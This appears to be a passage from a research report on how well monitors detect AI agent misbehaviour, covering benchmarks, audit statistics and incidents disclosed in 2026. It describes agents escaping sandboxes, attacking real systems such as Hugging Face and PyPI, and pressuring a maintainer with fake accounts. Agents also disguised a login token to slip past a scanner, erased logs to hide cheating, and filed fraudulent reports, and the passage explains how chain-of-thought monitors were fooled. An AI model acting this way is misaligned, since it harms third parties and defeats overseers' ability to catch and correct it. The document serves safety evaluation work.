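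One discussion group at the FAR.AI workshop ranked ideas for better tests. Its members had little enthusiasm for transcripts of models told to lie. They most liked a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another team, which may question the model, tries to catch it. They also liked bluffing games, where researchers can check who said something false from the rules and the hidden cards. But players are expected to bluff in these games, so it is unclear how well catching bluffs predicts catching a model that deceives its developers.

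### Benchmarks of labelled misbehaviour

For targets other than deception, careful design can remove much of the doubt about labels. *AutoMonitor-Bench* contains 1,505 pairs of responses to the same request, one with misbehaviour and one without. To collect examples of sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user, it added a misleading hint to a question and kept only cases in which the model answered correctly without the hint but gave the suggested wrong answer with it. The label comes from comparing two responses, so it requires no theory of what the model believed, but with only one comparison, the answer may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. For specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in the task, two experts had to agree on every label.

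These precautions make the labels more reliable, but requiring two experts to agree also removes borderline cases, which makes the remaining cases less typical. Because half of the samples contain misbehaviour, the benchmark cannot show the precision that developers would get at a realistic base rate.

Across 22 language models acting as monitors, miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and monitors with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms. When monitors had to quote evidence for each alarm, they missed fewer overt safety violations but flagged many more harmless responses. The requirement helped little with sycophancy, perhaps because its signs are spread through a response and no single passage proves it.

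*AutoMonitor-Bench* found the same failure to generalise as the lie-detector study, on targets that are easier to label. When a small model was fine-tuned on examples of insecure code and similar violations, its miss rate on new examples of the same kind fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Even after training on all 153,581 available examples, the miss rate on unseen forms of specification gaming was 70%, compared with 49% before any fine-tuning. Doubtful labels are therefore unlikely to fully explain why lie detectors transfer poorly.

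### Searching without labels

A benchmark can contain only misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of. *Hodoscope* gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair software. Some agents had looked up the official repair in the project's version history. Claude Opus 4.6 rated one such action as routine investigation, and identified the problem only after reading a report that explained the trick.

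*Hodoscope* looks for differences between groups of agents instead. A language model summarises each action in general terms, so the same trick in two different projects gets nearly the same description. The software places similar descriptions close together on a map and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. A person then reads a few examples from each highlighted area and decides whether they are misbehaviour.

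Across three tests, the method would cut the amount reviewers have to read by a factor of 6 to 23. In a test where 1.1% of the actions were clear cheating, reviewers would reach the first case after about 4 actions, compared with 91 if they read at random. The discovery in the Commit0 programming test was also unusually well confirmed, without any judgement about a model's intentions. After the organisers removed the version history that agents had been copying from, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

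But the search needs a suitable comparison, because no group stands out if every model cheats in the same way and equally often. A single incident will not form a visible cluster, and at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a log of 26,000 actions would probably contain no incidents. The method is so best at finding common kinds of misbehaviour, and much less suited to finding rare catastrophic acts. It also doesn't estimate recall. Estimating recall would require a large random audit sample, as it does for banks looking for undetected fraud.

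Developers can turn what a search finds into labelled examples for a monitor, but these can make the monitor worse. *Hodoscope* added six discovered examples of cheating to the instructions of several judges. GPT-4o mini's AUROC improved from 0.62 to 0.68. But the recall of GPT-5.4 mini, a much stronger judge, fell from 86% to 58% at a false alarm rate of 5%, possibly because it focused on the listed tricks and missed others.

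## From monitor test scores to claims about deployed AI systems

A benchmark tests a monitor on transcripts that people have chosen and labelled. To rely on the monitor, a developer needs to know how often it misses serious acts in real use, where transcripts are unlabelled and nearly all harmless. Much of the evidence on this comes from incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, often long after they happened.

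### What developers monitor

OpenAI has long run monitors that read its models' chains of thought. But according to its technical report on a July 2026 incident, which happened during a test, it had concentrated them on agents writing code inside the company rather than on research work such as training runs and tests. OpenAI has since extended the monitors to training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

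Customers get less protection. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, the monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions after they occur, so a harmful action may be complete before anyone learns of it. For some requests the monitor can send an alert but not stop the conversation, and it does not cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface. These gaps reduce recall, as exclusions from the operating scope do.

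Developers often learn what their tests missed by using their models internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post some results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI, whose existing tests had not revealed such behaviour, paused access to the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviours of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview also emerged only in monitored internal use.

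User complaints can also reveal misses, and they don't depend on the monitor. OpenAI gives the example of a user who had felt a strong earthquake and kept questioning an assistant that wrongly insisted there was no evidence of one nearby. But when an agent works unattended overnight, no user is there to complain.

Anthropic ran what is probably the largest published search for misses, looking through about 481 million stored transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had attacked real systems. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. At ten minutes each, one person would have needed more than 750 years of full-time work to read them, so Anthropic had Claude read them. The search found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

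The search found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but that result would support a recall of only 47% or more even if the cases were independent. They were not, because all four occurred in tests built by the same outside company. Anthropic also designed the search after discovering them. In addition, Claude may miss the same things when reviewing a transcript that it missed when producing it.

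### A day of alarms

Suppose a developer's agents produce a million transcripts a day, and one in 100,000 contains serious misbehaviour. The monitor has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| | Per day |
|---|---|
| Transcripts with serious misbehaviour | 10 |
| Caught | 8 |
| Missed | 2 |
| False alarms | 1,000 |
| Time to review all alarms, at ten minutes each | 168 hours |

The developer needs 21 reviewers working eight hours every day, and each of them will see a real case about once every two and a half days. Ten minutes per review is also optimistic for long tasks, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The false alarm rate has to be far lower for alerts that wake people at night. A team that can tolerate five false pages a day needs a rate of no more than 1 in 200,000.

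The developer in this example doesn't know that recall is 80%, but could try to check it with an audit sample. If ten more reviewers together read 500 random unflagged transcripts a day, they will read 15,000 in a month. Even if they find no misbehaviour, as many as 1 in 5,000 unflagged transcripts could still contain some, which is 6,000 a month. The monitor caught 240, so its recall could be as low as 4%.

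To show that recall is at least 50%, the reviewers would have to read 375,000 transcripts and find no misses, which would take about 260 people. If the true recall is 80%, they would still have a 53% chance of finding at least one of the month's 60 misses, which would weaken the limit. Having a model read the transcripts could make an audit of this size affordable for a developer, but the audit would then overlook whatever both that model and the monitor miss.

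If the target catastrophe occurs once in a billion transcripts, the developer will see one about every three years, and random audits provide practically no information about it.

### How incidents came to light

The July incident began with tests of the hacking ability of OpenAI's agents, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

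OpenAI had several warnings. According to its technical report, around 26 May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an internal software store as a message board. On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning of the research network. Staff traced this to the hacking test and decided they did not need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July triggered another alert, OpenAI closed the hole the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents found another way out within days and breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, while investigating a new security alert.

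The security tools had therefore raised true alarms before the breach, but the response was too weak to prevent it. As with the sepsis alerts, the relevant measure is the combined recall of the detector and the people who act on its alarms. To fix this, the new rule requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show that the alarm is false, but it will work only if false alarms are rare enough for staff to keep obeying it.

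The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the agents had internet access. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute had no monitor watching the agents as they worked, and noticed only because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

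Other incidents took longer to find. Anthropic found three of its four by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the batch in August only because it was collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September. Outsiders reported other incidents. On 29 July, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told OpenAI that a model had exploited a real website whose name happened to match that of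 a fictional target.

### Why known incidents do not give recall

If developers treated these incidents as ground truth and counted how many a monitor catches, they would, as with money laundering, measure recall only on the known cases, and true recall could be far lower.

The undiscovered cases probably differ from the known ones, because incidents tend to come to light when they leave traces outside the transcript. The agents in the known cases crashed a server, attacked another company or sent data through an anonymity network, whereas an agent that quietly weakened research code would do none of these things. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled mostly from public reports, acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

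Published lists also leave out cases that developers know about. OpenAI's agents made thousands of posts on a German wiki for software developers, starting in mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this because it was similar to incidents it had already shared. A list that omits repeats can't show how common each kind of failure is, though it may be a sensible way to inform the public about the kinds that occur. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers made the case public by rebuilding deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They found roughly 17,000 posts, which were easy to spot because the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, but might have gone unnoticed on a busy site.

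The count also depends on what developers treat as one incident. AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions, but most came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so for a monitor they are closer to one event than to 19.

A fixed test like AISI's can at least show how often a model misbehaves in that test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate would be between about 11% and 35%. But one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent. This is also not the rate in ordinary use, where people do not ask the model to carry out a cyberattack.

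### Testing monitors on past incidents

After an incident, developers usually check whether their current monitors would have caught it. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Catch these behaviours reliably |
| Classifiers for hacking requests, used with the public model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
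| Classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code, its programming tool | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Missed one and caught the others |

Catching two out of three is compatible with any recall between 9% and 99%, so these results are most useful for showing how a monitor fails. The chain-of-thought monitors missed the most worrying incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most people install Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. The monitors were meant to detect sabotage and reckless behaviour, but they treated this description as true and rated the actions as doing no real harm.

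OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, and acknowledges that hindsight has improved the monitoring's recall for this type of behaviour. Google's replay of the Turkish earthquake has the same weakness. Paging the team also would not have guaranteed that anyone stopped the test.

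For its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out and never ran. If developers grade severity partly by the actual outcome, they will count some dangerous misses as minor, and recall for serious events will look too high. OpenAI also cautions that a model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so a run without an alarm may have contained no misbehaviour to catch.

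### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Developers can study behaviour that a single run would almost never show by asking a model the same question thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this repeated sampling to predict what a model will do over many more queries than anyone has tested. They measure each query's elicitation probability, p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a bad answer may still have a p of one in a million.

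Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score,

score = −log(−log p),

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It corresponds to one of the three shapes that the theory allows for the far end of a distribution.

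If p is written as 1 in 10^x, the straight line means that x shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if x is 6 for the worst query in 100 and 4 for the worst in 1,000, it has shrunk by a third, so the forecast reduces x by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase.

| Worst query out of | Chance of a bad answer | |
|---|---|---|
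| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Small measurement errors grow as the line extends. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a p of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the last forecast would be about 1 in 340.

The total risk can be high even if every query looks safe. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is over 99%.

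Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 500,000. They compared the method with a simpler one, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table shows their average errors converted into factors, so a factor of 50 means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

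| Forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries with a high elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |

The tail method was clearly better than the bell curve, but an error by a factor of 50 is large. Of the forecasts of the highest probability, 72% were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been far off. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which matters because low forecasts give false reassurance.

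The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under different background instructions. Their forecasts of the share of instructions that would lead to such a choice were typically off by a factor of 11. The test used artificial multiple-choice questions, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may behave differently on open-ended tasks.

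The forecasts depend on the tail being smooth, meaning that the worst queries in deployment continue the pattern of the worst in the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these, and its ten highest scores would then give no sign of them. Yet a deployment with 100,000 queries would contain about two. Jones and colleagues warn that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, and never forecast for deployments more than about 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000.

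A developer could adapt the method to monitors by counting only answers that show the behaviour but that the monitor does not flag. This would forecast misses directly, but somebody would have to recognise those answers without the monitor's help, which nobody can do reliably for deception. Testing agents this way would also take far more computation than testing answers to questions, because a developer might have to run 1,000 tasks of 20 hours each 100 times.

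### How AI models differ from earthquakes

AI models, like fraudsters but unlike earthquakes, may change their behavior to avoid a detector. When OpenAI's long-running model tried to recover other systems' solutions to a problem, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when needed. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that checked actions one at a time, so OpenAI now monitors the whole sequence. In Scientific American, Stephen Casper of Harvard expressed surprise that OpenAI had not done this before. In the tests behind the Hugging Face breach, models sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents.

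Training can produce the same effect without the model planning it. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who explains that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more common. Suppose a model has 100 equally common ways to cheat, and a monitor catches 90 of them. If developers penalise the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm, training may remove those 90 and leave the other ten. The monitor's recall would then fall from 90% to zero, even though nobody had changed the monitor.

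Models can also recognise tests, which makes stand-in events harder to interpret. A model that suspects a test may behave well, giving developers too few examples of misbehaviour, or it may behave worse than it would in the world because it believes nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications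 could make monitoring harder, as happened when chain-of-thought monitors missed the PyPI attack.

Evidence about AI models goes out of date quickly. The faults under Cascadia will be much the same in 20 years, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach, had a successor by October. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise similar to its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI's 19 published cases span about nine months, or roughly two a month. At that rate, collecting the 59 events needed to support a claim of 95% recall would take more than two years, and the events would come from several generations of models. Anthropic says monitoring also gets harder as models advance.

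Finally, the detector may resemble what it monitors. Unlike a wildfire camera and a wildfire, which have no common cause of failure except conditions such as smoke, two language models may fail for the same reasons, and developers often use one to monitor another that learned from similar text or sometimes belongs to the same family. In OpenAI's most recent published case, from 6 October, a model that the company used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

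Anthropic's experiments suggest a partial remedy. Anthropic gave other copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from the PyPI incident, without the preceding reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. A second monitor that sees only actions and their results might therefore catch attacks that a monitor that reads the full reasoning excuses, even if both use the same model.

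### What developers can do that seismologists cannot

AI developers do have an advantage over people in the other fields, because they can keep a log of everything an agent does and search it again when they learn what to look for. AISI went back through all 122 runs after its alert, whereas a fire agency cannot return to a hillside to see what its cameras missed last year. Complete logs preserve the evidence until somebody has a better way to label it, though they don't solve the labelling problem. Developers still have to know which logs to search, as Anthropic found when its first search left out the batch with the fourth incident.

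Developers can also rerun an incident from any point and change one detail, whereas seismologists cannot rerun an earthquake to find out how often one that stopped at magnitude 7 would have grown to magnitude 9. When Anthropic reran the PyPI attack, making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the good outcome had been partly luck.

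Reruns can also supply many test cases. If a model attacks in 80% of reruns, about 374 reruns will produce 299 attacks, and catching them all supports a recall of at least 99% for that model in that scenario. At an attack rate of 30%, this takes about 1,000 reruns. But attacks from one scenario resemble each other, as fires from one windstorm do. If a monitor catches 300 attacks from ten scenarios, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the attacks count as about 44 independent events and support a recall of at least 93%. Adding scenarios therefore helps more than adding reruns.

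Someone still has to think of the scenarios to test. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added one, and says other gaps probably remain.
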